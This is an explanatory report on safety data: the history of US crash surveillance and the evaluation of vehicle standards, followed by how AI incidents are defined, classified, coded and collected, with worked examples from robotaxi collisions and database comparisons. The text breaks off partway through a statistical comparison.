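About 20 specialist teams investigated selected crashes in great detail, at around $2,000 a case. In five years they had studied some 6,000 crashes, but only 2,500 of these had reached the computer file. The teams chose cases that interested them, favouring crashes with injuries, severe damage, or a surprising mismatch between the two. Police forces recorded far more crashes, but states used different forms and different thresholds for reporting. Police in a city with a lot of crime might ignore collisions that a small town's police would write up.

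Records that include only injured people can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people with belts and 1,000 without are in crashes, and belts halve the risk of injury from 20 to 10 per cent. A file of only the injured would contain 200 people without belts and 100 with them. Belt wearers would make up a third of the file, though they were half of the people in the crashes, and every one of them in the file would have been hurt. A careless reader would conclude that few people wear belts and that belts do not work. The Office warned against this mistake, and the Cornell project had been open to a version of it because it recorded only crashes that injured someone.

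The solution is to select crashes by how violent they were, regardless of how badly anyone was hurt. But when Ford compared investigators' estimates of impact speed with recorder readings from 20 crashes, the estimates were nearly 15 miles per hour too high on average.

Even an unbiased file has to be very large, because few crashes kill anyone. Suppose that 0.06 per cent of people wearing an existing restraint die when they crash, and that a new design should reduce this by a tenth, to 0.054 per cent. If a proportion *p* of *n* people die, the standard error of that proportion (its typical random error) is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For 95 per cent confidence that the new design is better, the expected drop of 0.006 percentage points should be about 1.6 standard errors. The standard error must then be 0.00375 percentage points, or 0.0000375, which gives

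*n* = 0.00054 / 0.0000375² = 384,000.

The Office calculated that researchers would need 768,000 reports if only half of the people in crashes used the new restraint. Side impacts make up a sixth of crashes, so answering the same question for side impacts alone would take 4.6 million reports. The Office therefore wanted between 500,000 and a million reports a year. It also priced several other remedies.

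| Remedy | What it would provide | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 to 1 million better police reports a year | Timely figures on which standards work, and warning of new problems | $3–10 million a year |
| Measuring the severity of those crashes, mainly from damage to the car | Comparisons between people in equally violent crashes | $10–20 million a year |
| 10,000 to 20,000 precise crash recorders | A check on cruder measures of severity | $2–4 million once, plus analysis |
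| Development of a recorder that costs about $2 | Severity readings that need no trained investigator | $500,000 once |
| A trial of passive restraints in 100,000 to 200,000 cars | Evidence about an expensive device before it becomes compulsory | $30–60 million once |

NHTSA was spending $5–6 million a year on crash data at the time, less than 0.03 per cent of the $22 billion that crashes cost the country. The Office thought the 100,000 recorders that had started the argument were more than research required but too few for a mass file.

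The Office also argued that prudent regulators would issue a standard only after they had measured how often the danger occurred and tested the remedy on a large scale. Congress had put rules before data nine years earlier. The Office had consulted NHTSA officials, university researchers, car companies, insurers and a consumer group, who overwhelmingly agreed that the data was inadequate, though many of them would also have used the new data or been paid to collect it.

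### A census of deaths and a sample of crashes

NHTSA began its census of fatal crashes in 1975 as the Fatal Accident Reporting System, now called the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS). According to NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System*, the census counts a crash if it involves a motor vehicle on a road normally open to the public and someone, inside a vehicle or not, dies of it within 30 days. The Cornell researchers had counted an injury as fatal only if the person died within 24 hours.

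NHTSA pays an agency in each state to supply the data. State analysts convert police reports, vehicle and licence files, death certificates, coroners' findings and ambulance records into a standard format, according to ODPHP's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System*. The shared format mattered a great deal, because NHTSA had already tried and failed to combine the states' own files. The reports were also cheap, at about $15 each according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

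Sebastian and Flemons, two statisticians who helped run FARS, wrote that NHTSA needed accident data to find safety problems and to judge objectively whether its standards worked. A census of deaths meets only part of that need, because it shows how many of the dead wore belts or had been drinking, but not how many belted or drunk people survived crashes. Without data on survivors, nobody can calculate directly how much a belt changes the chance of dying in a crash.

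The National Automotive Sampling System (NASS) was supposed to fill that gap. NHTSA had first tried sampling on a smaller scale in 1974 and 1975, when it studied recent models towed from crashes in five areas and their occupants, including those who were unhurt, at about $100 a crash. For NASS, statisticians selected areas across the country, then crashes within each area. Investigators examined the damaged vehicles, the scene and the injuries to find out why people were or were not hurt.

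The plan was for 75 areas and 18,000 crashes a year. By 1980 teams were working in 50 areas, and the other 25 were never funded, according to NHTSA's *Report to Congress* (2011). By the mid-1980s the sample was too small to explain injuries or produce sound national estimates, so in 1988 NHTSA split the work between two systems.

| System | Crashes covered | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| FARS, from 1975 | Every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days | People, vehicles and circumstances, from official records |
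| General Estimates System, from 1988 | A sample of all crashes reported to police | Whatever the police report contains |
| Crashworthiness Data System, from 1988 | A sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing | Detailed findings on damage, the scene and the causes of injury |

The country gained representative crash data, but far less than its advisers wanted. NHTSA planned to investigate 8,000 crashes a year for the Crashworthiness Data System. It cut the number to 4,500 in 1991, and twenty years later it was struggling to manage even that. The larger General Estimates System was planned to use 50,000 police reports a year, a tenth of the minimum that the Office of Technology Assessment had recommended.

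Surveillance of injuries in general came later still. In 1985 *Injury in America*, a report by a committee of the National Research Council and the Institute of Medicine, called for a national centre for injury research at the Centers for Disease Control. The agency started an injury programme soon afterwards and made it a full centre in 1992. In 2000 the hospital network that had long reported injuries from consumer products began to cover injuries of every kind.

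### From standards to recalls

A company could challenge a new standard in court before anyone had to comply. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) reports that NHTSA lost six of the ten cases decided between 1968 and 1978. The defeats included its two most ambitious rules, on passive restraints and antilock brakes. Judges asked for real-world evidence that the technology was practicable. Little such evidence existed, because NHTSA was trying to make companies develop equipment they did not yet sell, and companies that sued before complying were not going to produce any.

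The 1966 act had also given the government power over recalls of defective vehicles, though Congress expected little of it. The courts were much more lenient about recalls. NHTSA had to show that more than a trivial number of some safety-related part had failed, but not why they had failed or that the failures had caused any accident or injury. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80. No major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986.

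Mashaw and Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), attributed this shift to "legal culture" rather than to industry pressure or a new idea of the public interest. They use the term to cover the courts, Congress and the public, all of which were suspicious of rules that bound a whole industry in advance but accepted action against products that had already failed.

Mashaw and Harfst think safety lost more than it gained from the shift to recalls. In a federal survey published in 2008, investigators traced only 130 of 5,471 crashes to the condition of the vehicle. This understates what recalls can do, because the survey looked for causes of crashes and would miss a seat back that collapses in a crash and injures the driver. One of the recall disputes of the 1970s was about seat backs. Mashaw and Harfst also cite an economic model in which a recall reduces accidents involving the recalled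 car model by about 10 per cent, but they found no solid evidence that the benefits of mass recalls match their costs.

Better data would have helped NHTSA keep writing standards. Gregory admitted that his staff were guessing, and guesses are easy to challenge in court. But the court that struck down most of the passive restraint rule faulted the test procedure as not objective enough, and another of the six defeats resulted from how the agency had conducted its rulemaking. More crash reports would not have fixed either problem. Ordinary crash data also could not have shown that a device worked when no car on the road had it. A field trial of the kind whose cost the Office of Technology Assessment estimated might have.

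The recall cases are stronger evidence for the legal explanation, because NHTSA won them without any accident data. The timing also fits. FARS began in 1975 and NASS in 1979, but Mashaw and Harfst describe the years from about 1987 to 2002 as an "Ice Age" for new rules. If a shortage of data had been the main obstacle, rulemaking should have recovered as the data improved.

Politics also did damage. After the passive restraint ruling, the only remaining option was an interlock that prevented a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Carmakers fitted it to 1974 models, and furious drivers wrote to Congress. Congress banned interlocks, even though supporters estimated that they could save 10,000 lives a year.

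The law professor Cary Coglianese told a Senate hearing in 2013 that a close look at the numbers does not support the claim that NHTSA's rulemaking slowed and recalls surged. Mashaw and Harfst reply that counts of rules are hard to compare across agencies. They also argue that the content of NHTSA's rules changed, since many of the later ones required equipment that manufacturers were already installing.

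### Did the standards save lives?

Seven years after the standards took effect, Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers had responded to them by taking more risks. On this theory, a driver weighs the time saved by going faster against the likelihood of a crash and the harm it would do. Belts and padding reduce that harm, so the driver speeds up. Economists call this risk compensation, or offsetting behaviour. Peltzman, an economist, worked from trends in national death figures. According to the summary in Robertson (1977), *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that additional deaths among people outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

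The theory is plausible. If standards reduce deaths per crash by 20 per cent among people in cars, crashes would have to rise by 25 per cent to cancel the benefit. A padded dashboard doesn't protect pedestrians, so any increase in crashes would harm them with no offsetting benefit.

Researchers could not tell from national death totals whether the number of crashes had changed or how deadly they were. They needed a representative record of crashes, including nonfatal ones, from before and after 1968, but none existed. FARS began too late to provide a baseline, and NASS began even later. Researchers therefore had to argue over annual totals and the economic variables that might explain them.

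The replies to Peltzman mostly found that the standards worked. Robertson pointed to several studies in which seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some kind of offsetting behaviour but had relied on aggregate data. Some drivers probably take more risks in safer cars, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

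NHTSA began to evaluate its standards in 1975. Kahane explains that its statisticians typically compare vehicles built just before a model received a technology with those built just after. By 2014 they had evaluated virtually every life-saving technology introduced since about 1960. The Regulatory Review reports that 31 types of technology were found to reduce the risk of death, whereas the 1975 study had counted only four standards as proven. Some of the 31 were newer than that study, but the difference suggests that many of the standards that looked unproven in 1975 were effective and had not yet been measured.

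Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, combined these results to estimate that the technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. The calculation starts from actual deaths. If 800 people die in cars with a device that reduces the risk of death by 20 per cent, 1,000 would have died without it, so the device saved 200. This assumes that the same crashes would have happened without the device. If a driver crashes only because the car feels safe, and survives because of an air bag, that driver still counts as a life saved. The estimate therefore cannot refute Peltzman by itself, and it is also the agency's assessment of its own work.

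The estimate also explains only part of the improvement in road safety. Deaths of people in cars and light trucks fell from 4.3 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1960 to 0.8 in 2012, a drop of 81 per cent. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology saved 27,621 lives in 2012. If nearly all of those people were in cars and light trucks, the rate without the technology would have been about 1.9, still about 56 per cent below the 1960 rate, and other changes must account for that drop.

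Manufacturers would have installed some of the safety equipment without a law. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. But Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, separate what the rules required from what companies did voluntarily, and attribute 27,723 of the deaths prevented in 2019, or about 70 per cent, to the rules. They estimate that the safety equipment has cost just over $1 trillion since 1968 and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits. Most of that benefit is the value they place on quality of life. The benefit is $3.7 trillion if they count only economic losses, such as medical bills and lost work.

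The yearly figures also help explain why the early dispute was so hard to settle. Standards apply only to new cars, and few people wore belts in the early years. The rules prevented an estimated 805 deaths in 1974, when about 45,000 people died on the roads. Changes in fuel prices, speed limits and the amount people drove could easily hide an effect of about 1.8 per cent. The voluntary improvements would have made the total effect larger, but they made it harder to tell what the law had achieved.

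By the same estimates, the rules prevented about 6,300 deaths between 1973 and 1978, before NASS had produced any data. If the government had waited for a representative sample of crashes before regulating, most of those people would probably have died. But without that sample, nobody could rank the standards that car buyers were paying billions of dollars a year for, and officials had to argue for passive restraints with estimates of lives saved that differed by a factor of three.

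## Defining an AI incident and classifying its harm

US states all count a crash death only if it occurs within 30 days of the crash, so officials can add the states' figures together. Counting AI incidents requires an equally firm case definition, then a harm taxonomy to sort the events that meet it. Two case definitions are in wide use, and they differ on near misses.

### What counts as an incident

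The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI incidents and related terms*). The harm can be an injury or damage to health (including mental health), disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is a hazard rather than an incident.

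The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm from AI, such as news stories and court filings. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began work on it in 2018. The project's slides, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), explain why it uses the word "incident". "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" would have excluded intentional harm, and "vulnerability" and "hazard" do not refer to events.

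The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event of "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Near harm means that the AI system helped to create a situation that could easily have hurt someone, and something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

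A near miss in Singapore in November 2026 shows the difference. A self-driving shuttle on trial for Grab, a ride-hailing company, was turning left at a green light as a girl stepped onto the road. *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (Chen, 2026) describes a video in which the vehicle did not stop before the crossing and a woman pulled the girl away. The transport regulator then told Grab to pause some of its testing (CNA, *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss*, 2026). The event is Incident 1832 in the AI Incident Database's *Automated driving systems* listing, but it is a hazard under the OECD's definition. If a city had one injury and nine near misses of this kind in a year, the AI Incident Database would report ten incidents and the OECD would report one.

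The OECD runs a monitor that applies its definition to news stories. *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (OECD, 2026), its entry for a similar event, is labeled a "hazard" because the robotaxi missed the toddler in its path. But the entry's AI-generated explanation also mentions distress from the event. Since the OECD treats psychological harm as harm to health, a strict coder could have called it an incident. Under the AI Incident Database's rule, whether the event counts as an incident would depend on what prevented the collision. If the car's own brakes did, as designed, the editors would probably leave the event out.

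Both approaches lose information. The OECD puts a child's narrow escape in the same category as a hazard that has not yet come close to hurting anyone. The AI Incident Database leaves out cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, although an increase in such cases is a warning sign. It would be better to record near misses separately and note whether chance, a person or a safeguard prevented the harm. Researchers tried part of this by including a field for near misses in an early classification of the database. The AI Incident Database shows 41 cases of harm, 15 near misses and 44 that were unclear or unknown. Public reports often do not contain enough detail to determine whether harm occurred or was narrowly avoided.

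The definitions also differ on causation. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They exclude a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme if ordinary access controls failed and no AI component played a part. Under the OECD's wording, someone could argue that the same leak counts because developing an AI system indirectly led to a breach of privacy.

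A case definition must also specify the unit of counting. One record in the AI Incident Database (2026) covers 13 times that Waymo robotaxis drove into closed motorway construction zones in April and May 2026. Waymo later recalled 3,871 driving systems. The same problem can therefore be counted as one incident, 13 events or 3,871 defective products. The database's editors may also keep one record for a whole campaign of AI-assisted fraud and another for a notable case within it. This helps people search the database, but anyone who adds up the records will count some harm twice.

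### The main classification schemes

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed its harm taxonomy to help policy researchers extract comparable facts from incident reports. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* summarise a version in which AI harm requires an entity that experienced a harm event or harm issue, and a direct link between that harm and the behaviour of an AI system. Coders distinguish harm that has occurred from harm that may occur, and tangible harm, such as injury, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. They also record details such as the sector and the degree of human oversight. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) warns that separating direct from indirect harm, and tangible from intangible harm, is harder than it first appears.

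CSET's definition is stricter than the database's, and it changes the distribution of incidents across sectors as well as their number. CSET's annotators coded 35 incidents in arts and entertainment, of which only 19 met CSET's definition of AI harm. In law enforcement, 14 of 16 did. Among the coded incidents, arts and entertainment therefore had more than twice as many as law enforcement under the database's definition, but only about a third more under CSET's.

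The CSET taxonomy has no scale for severity or for how widely a harm spreads, so researchers cannot use it to rank a wrongful arrest against a data leak. CSET left both scales to future versions. It stopped coding incidents in June 2024, after nearly 300.

Researchers at MIT built on CSET's work by adding severity ratings. Their tracker, described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, rates every incident in the AI Incident Database in 13 categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and damage to human rights. Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, reads the reports and assigns the ratings, so researchers can look for severe cases among far more incidents than CSET's annotators could code by hand.

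The MIT scale's lowest rating, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, so it doesn't distinguish unreported harm from no harm. If a news story about a crash does not mention the victim's later nightmares, the psychological harm is rated negligible. The scale also rates one incident at a time, so it cannot measure harm that builds up across many events, such as the loss of jobs.

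The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* describes two other MIT taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records who or what was responsible (a human, an AI system or something else) and whether the outcome was intended. The domain taxonomy sorts incidents by area of risk, such as malicious actors. The MIT team first used both to organise risks it had extracted from other sources, so they are useful for comparing the risks people have written about with the incidents that happen. Neither taxonomy records how badly anyone was hurt, and the causal categories fit poorly when a person and an AI system both contributed.

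The OECD's common reporting framework is a form rather than a coding scheme for researchers. Its purpose is to let countries exchange reports in a shared format. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible questions from four existing systems and kept 29. Seven are mandatory:

- the title
- a description
- the AI system's relation to the incident
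- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

The date, the country, the name of the system and the company behind it are all optional on the form. A report that answers every mandatory question may therefore be impossible to assign to a year or a product, and difficult to match with another report of the same event. National authorities can make more questions mandatory, and any authority that wants to count incidents should start with these four. The form also has no measure of exposure. The closest item is breadth of deployment, which has four levels, from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries.

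### Coding one collision

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off (AI Incident Database's *Automated braking system* listing). The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, and the car had no safety operator (NTD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation*). Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. The child walked to the pavement and the company called 911 (KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*).

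A coder could reach these answers by taking the four parts of CSET's definition in order and then going through the main questions on the OECD form.

| Question | CSET taxonomy | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed? | A specific person whom someone could identify | Children |
| What was the harm? | A tangible harm event | Physical harm, one injury |
| How bad was it? | No severity scale | "Incident", since minor injuries are not serious harm |
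| What was the AI system's part? | Directly linked, though a coder could answer "maybe" | Contributing factor |
| How independent was the system? | Level 1, no simultaneous human oversight | High-action autonomy |
| Where did it happen? | Transportation, with physical objects involved | Transportation, in the United States |

The AI system's part in the harm is harder to classify. CSET's annotators had to consider what would have happened if the technology had acted differently. A slower car might have stopped in time, which supports a "yes". But Waymo, citing its own model, says an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. A coder who compares the car with a human driver instead of a slower car might conclude that the technology reduced the harm. The OECD form is also hard to apply. "Direct cause" requires a malfunction or a wrong output, which the early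 reports do not establish. "Human error" covers mistakes by the system's developers, operators and users, but the driver who double-parked was none of these and fits only under "other".

Anyone who merges the two datasets could also misread the autonomy codes, because CSET gives its lowest number to the most independent systems, while the OECD's list runs from no autonomy to high autonomy.

These codes would help an analyst find similar events. The CSET codes group the collision with other transport cases that had no human supervision, which might lead a regulator to consider requiring safety operators. The OECD codes would make it easier for another country to check whether the same system had hurt children there. Neither set includes the SUV or the car's speed, so those details would appear only in the written description.

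A Haddon matrix has a place for both. For AI, the vehicle column can become the AI system and the company that runs it, and the person column can cover bystanders as well as users. The measures in italics are possibilities that nobody has tested against this collision.

| | People | AI system and operator | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the collision | A child runs into the road. *Crossing guards at drop-off time* | The car passes the school at about 17 mph. *A lower top speed near schools* | A double-parked SUV hides the child. *Enforcement of parking rules* |
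| During the collision | Nobody in the car can take over. *A safety operator with a brake* | The car brakes to under 6 mph. *Earlier braking and a softer front end* | The reports mention no factor. *Raised crossings that slow all traffic* |
| After the collision | The child walks to the pavement. *A medical check in every case* | Waymo calls 911. *Automatic alerts and protected sensor records* | State and federal agencies investigate. *Power to require changes across the fleet* |

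The speeds allow a rough check on one of these measures, driving slower. Over a given distance, steady braking reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Here that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. So a car traveling slightly under 16 miles per hour that braked just as hard from the same point would have stopped before it reached the child. The figures are approximate and come from the company, and a running child might have been somewhere else by then. Still, a small reduction in speed looks promising, and an investigator could not have learned this from either set of codes.

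The matrix also works for harm that involves no physical force. In one case on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page, an AI tool transcribing a medical appointment reportedly added a false statement about drug use to an Australian patient's record. The "before" row would cover the error and the doctor's chance to catch it. The "during" row would cover the time the false statement stayed in the record, where other staff might rely on it. That phase lasts a fraction of a second in a collision but could last months here, leaving much more time to intervene. A correction in the "after" row would have to reach every copy of the record.

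### Measuring agreement between coders

If two trained people read the same report and assign different codes, the resulting statistics will depend on who did the coding. The simplest test is to have both code the same reports and see how often they agree. But coders who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

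Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, two coders decide whether each of 100 reports describes an incident.

| | B: incident | B: not an incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
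| A: incident | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: not an incident | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The coders agree on 85 reports, so *p*ₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would choose "incident" in 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 per cent of cases and "not an incident" in 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 per cent, so *p*ₑ is 0.65. Kappa is 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57, which means the coders achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Researchers often treat values above about 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong, but these cut-offs are conventions.

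Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories, and the worst harms are rare. Suppose two coders rate 100 reports. Both rate the same report as catastrophic, and each gives that rating to three others that the other coder does not. They agree on 94 reports, but chance alone would produce agreement on 92.3, so kappa is only about 0.22. A project that published only the 94 per cent would look reliable, even though its coders disagreed on six of the seven reports that at least one of them rated catastrophic. For scales with several levels, weighted kappa counts a gap of one level as a smaller disagreement than a gap of four.

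There is little public evidence on how reliable the existing schemes are. At CSET, two annotators coded each incident independently, then colleagues reviewed the codes and checked a random selection. This should have caught many mistakes, but it does not measure how closely the annotators agreed. The AI Incident Database publishes individual annotators' codes, so an outside researcher could calculate kappa for each field.

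The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that its language model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The promised article with the details is not out yet, and without the figures this result is hard to interpret, because two experts might agree well or badly. The comparison may also overstate how well the model performs, because a consensus evens out individual mistakes, so a human expert would usually agree with it more often than with one other expert.

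The OECD's monitor also relies on language models. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, one model filters out irrelevant events and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models then classify each news article about an event, and the event gets the most common label. If two of three articles are labeled as hazards, the event is classified as a hazard, even if only the third mentions an injury. The OECD's account of the method doesn't report how closely the models agree with human coders.

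High agreement would not prove that the codes are right, because two copies of the same language model, or two people with the same vague instructions, may make the same mistake. A better check would compare the codes based on news reports with what investigators found in a sample of incidents they examined closely.

### Design errors that distort the figures

Some schemes mix causes with harms. The OECD's framework lists failure to comply with the law as one way an AI system can relate to an incident, and gives the example of a system that violates users' privacy rights. But the same form already lists a breach of rights as a type of harm. Another option on the form combines overreliance with deliberate misuse. It puts a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion from an AI tool in the same category as someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent, though the two problems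 need different remedies. MIT's "malicious actors" domain names a cause, and the resulting harm could be financial, psychological or physical. People designing a scheme can avoid this confusion by asking separately what happened, who was hurt and how, and what contributed.

The OECD's severity scale runs from hazard and serious hazard to incident, serious incident and disaster. It combines whether harm occurred with how bad it was or could have been, which is a problem because a serious hazard may matter more than a minor incident. The Cornell researchers avoided this by grading crashes and injuries on separate scales. Some legal reporting duties depend on whether an incident is classed as serious.

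Users of the MIT AI Risk Repository can sort incidents by their highest score in any harm category, and one preset search does this. Sorting this way treats a level 4 financial loss as equal to a level 4 injury, but using the same five levels for both doesn't make them equal. Auto safety analysts compared different harms by putting a dollar value on lost quality of life, which is open to dispute but lets critics see the assumption. Without a common unit, it is safer to publish a separate series for each type of harm.

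Changes in how a database collects and classifies incidents can create false trends. The OECD switched from older machine-learning methods to its current ones in November 2024 and is still relabelling the earlier records. MIT's tracker began with ten harm categories and later added three. By 2022, the AI Incident Database had a backlog of reports that did not meet its definition of an incident, and its editors began to classify such reports as "issues" (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). Version 2 of the database's guide appeared in October 2026. Atherton and McGregor warn that even merging two names for the same company can change its total without any new incident.

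Some of this change is unavoidable. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the database is still constantly refining its criteria after eight years, and that AI incidents keep involving contexts and failures that nobody foresaw. McGregor also points to H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define terms such as "hazard", "failure" and "safety incident". A statute would make the vocabulary more stable but a poor definition harder to correct.

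People who run a surveillance system can change its rules and still compare counts across years if they keep the original reports and code a sample under both versions. Suppose the annual count rises from 400 to 520 in the year a new definition takes effect. Coders review a sample of old reports and find 120 incidents under the old definition and 150 under the new one. The count is 1.25 times as high under the new definition, so the 520 incidents correspond to about 416 under the old one, a rise of 4 per cent rather than 30. This adjustment assumes that the ratio is the same for old and new reports, which coders should check by applying both definitions to a sample from the new year.

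## Collecting incidents when nobody is required to report them

No law requires anyone to report most kinds of AI harm, so the largest public collections depend on journalists to write about an event and on volunteers or software to find the article. Dixon and Frase (2024) call this citizen reporting in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. They distinguish it from voluntary reporting, in which an agency or professional body invites people to report, and from mandatory reporting, in which the law requires organisations to report.

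### How a news story becomes an incident

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, to the AI Incident Database. Editors, some of them volunteers, decide whether the event meets the database's definition of an incident. If it does, they attach the report to an existing incident or give the event a new number. In September 2023 the database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, or about five each, so counting reports measures press coverage rather than the number of incidents.

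The numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), and the near miss in Singapore that November is number 1832. Editors added 109 incidents from February to April and 148 from May to July. This 36 per cent increase does not mean that harm rose by the same amount because, as Atherton notes, the records added in a given period do not all describe events from that period.

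Most submissions come from a small group of people. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, or 84 per cent, an average of about 40 each. If a few of these people lost interest, or became interested in a new kind of harm, the database's figures would change without any change in the amount of harm.

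The OECD's monitor is much larger than the AI Incident Database because software collects its news articles as well as classifying them. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* says the monitor gained about 330 reports a month in 2025. By April 2026 it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the database listed 1,460 incidents. Some of the monitor's entries are not single events, because it tends to pick up articles that combine several events into a story about a trend. Its entries for October 2026 also include Microsoft's launch of a product for controlling AI agents.

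In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined these two collections with a third, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC). They first joined records that shared an article link or a database number. They then used a language model to discard events from the OECD's monitor in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. Finally, they used the model to compare records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and to identify those that described the same incident. Uncertain matches were kept separate, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate.

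This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor. The monitor had listed 9,218 incidents five months earlier, so screening, merging and overlap with the other two databases must account for at least a third of them. The monitor's raw total is not a reliable count of the separate AI incidents that the press has found.

### Which harms the press finds

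For a harm to enter a news-based database, somebody has to notice it and recognise that an AI system was involved. That person has to tell others, a journalist has to publish the story, and a contributor or a program has to find it. If each of these five steps happened half the time (a figure invented for illustration), the database would contain about 3 per cent of incidents.

Some harms are much more likely to be recorded than others. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian has witnesses and displays the company's name. Someone who is refused a loan may never learn that a model made the decision. Press coverage also varies among recorded incidents. The 75 self-driving incidents in one analysis had 565 reports, or about 7.5 each. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) covers 962 incidents of all kinds with 4,743 reports, or about five each. AIAAIC's editors deliberately add to this bias by judging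 submissions partly on their impact and volume.

Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A map of incidents by country would therefore partly show where the press is free, well staffed and easy for contributors to read. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) found that AI developers, the organisations that adopt their systems and government bodies rarely report incidents, so they do little to fill the gaps with other cases they know about.

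Incidents also reach databases late. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date each harm began with the incident's date in the database. Where they knew both, the typical gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of incidents it was at least 485 days. The latest months in such a database therefore look safer than they were. Epidemiologists correct for this with a method called nowcasting. If past experience suggests that 40 per cent of incidents appear within four months, and the database has 12 incidents so far from a month that ended four months ago, the eventual total will probably be about 30.

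Databases can also influence the news coverage they depend on. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post stating that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline attributing a similar finding to a "study". Stories like this probably make editors more willing to cover the next deepfake fraud, and that coverage adds to the database's count.

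### A comparison with mandatory collision reports

To find out how much these biases matter, researchers need a better count of the same harm. California has one for self-driving cars. Companies that test them on its public roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. They also report how many miles their cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports, month by month, with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

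They describe the overlap as 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. They treated the collision reports as the closest available approximation to the truth and made three comparisons.

The first was the correlation between the monthly counts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the counts rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other. Shifting the database's series by up to six months in either direction, to allow for delays in press coverage, raised the correlation to at most 0.199. None of these values was statistically significant.

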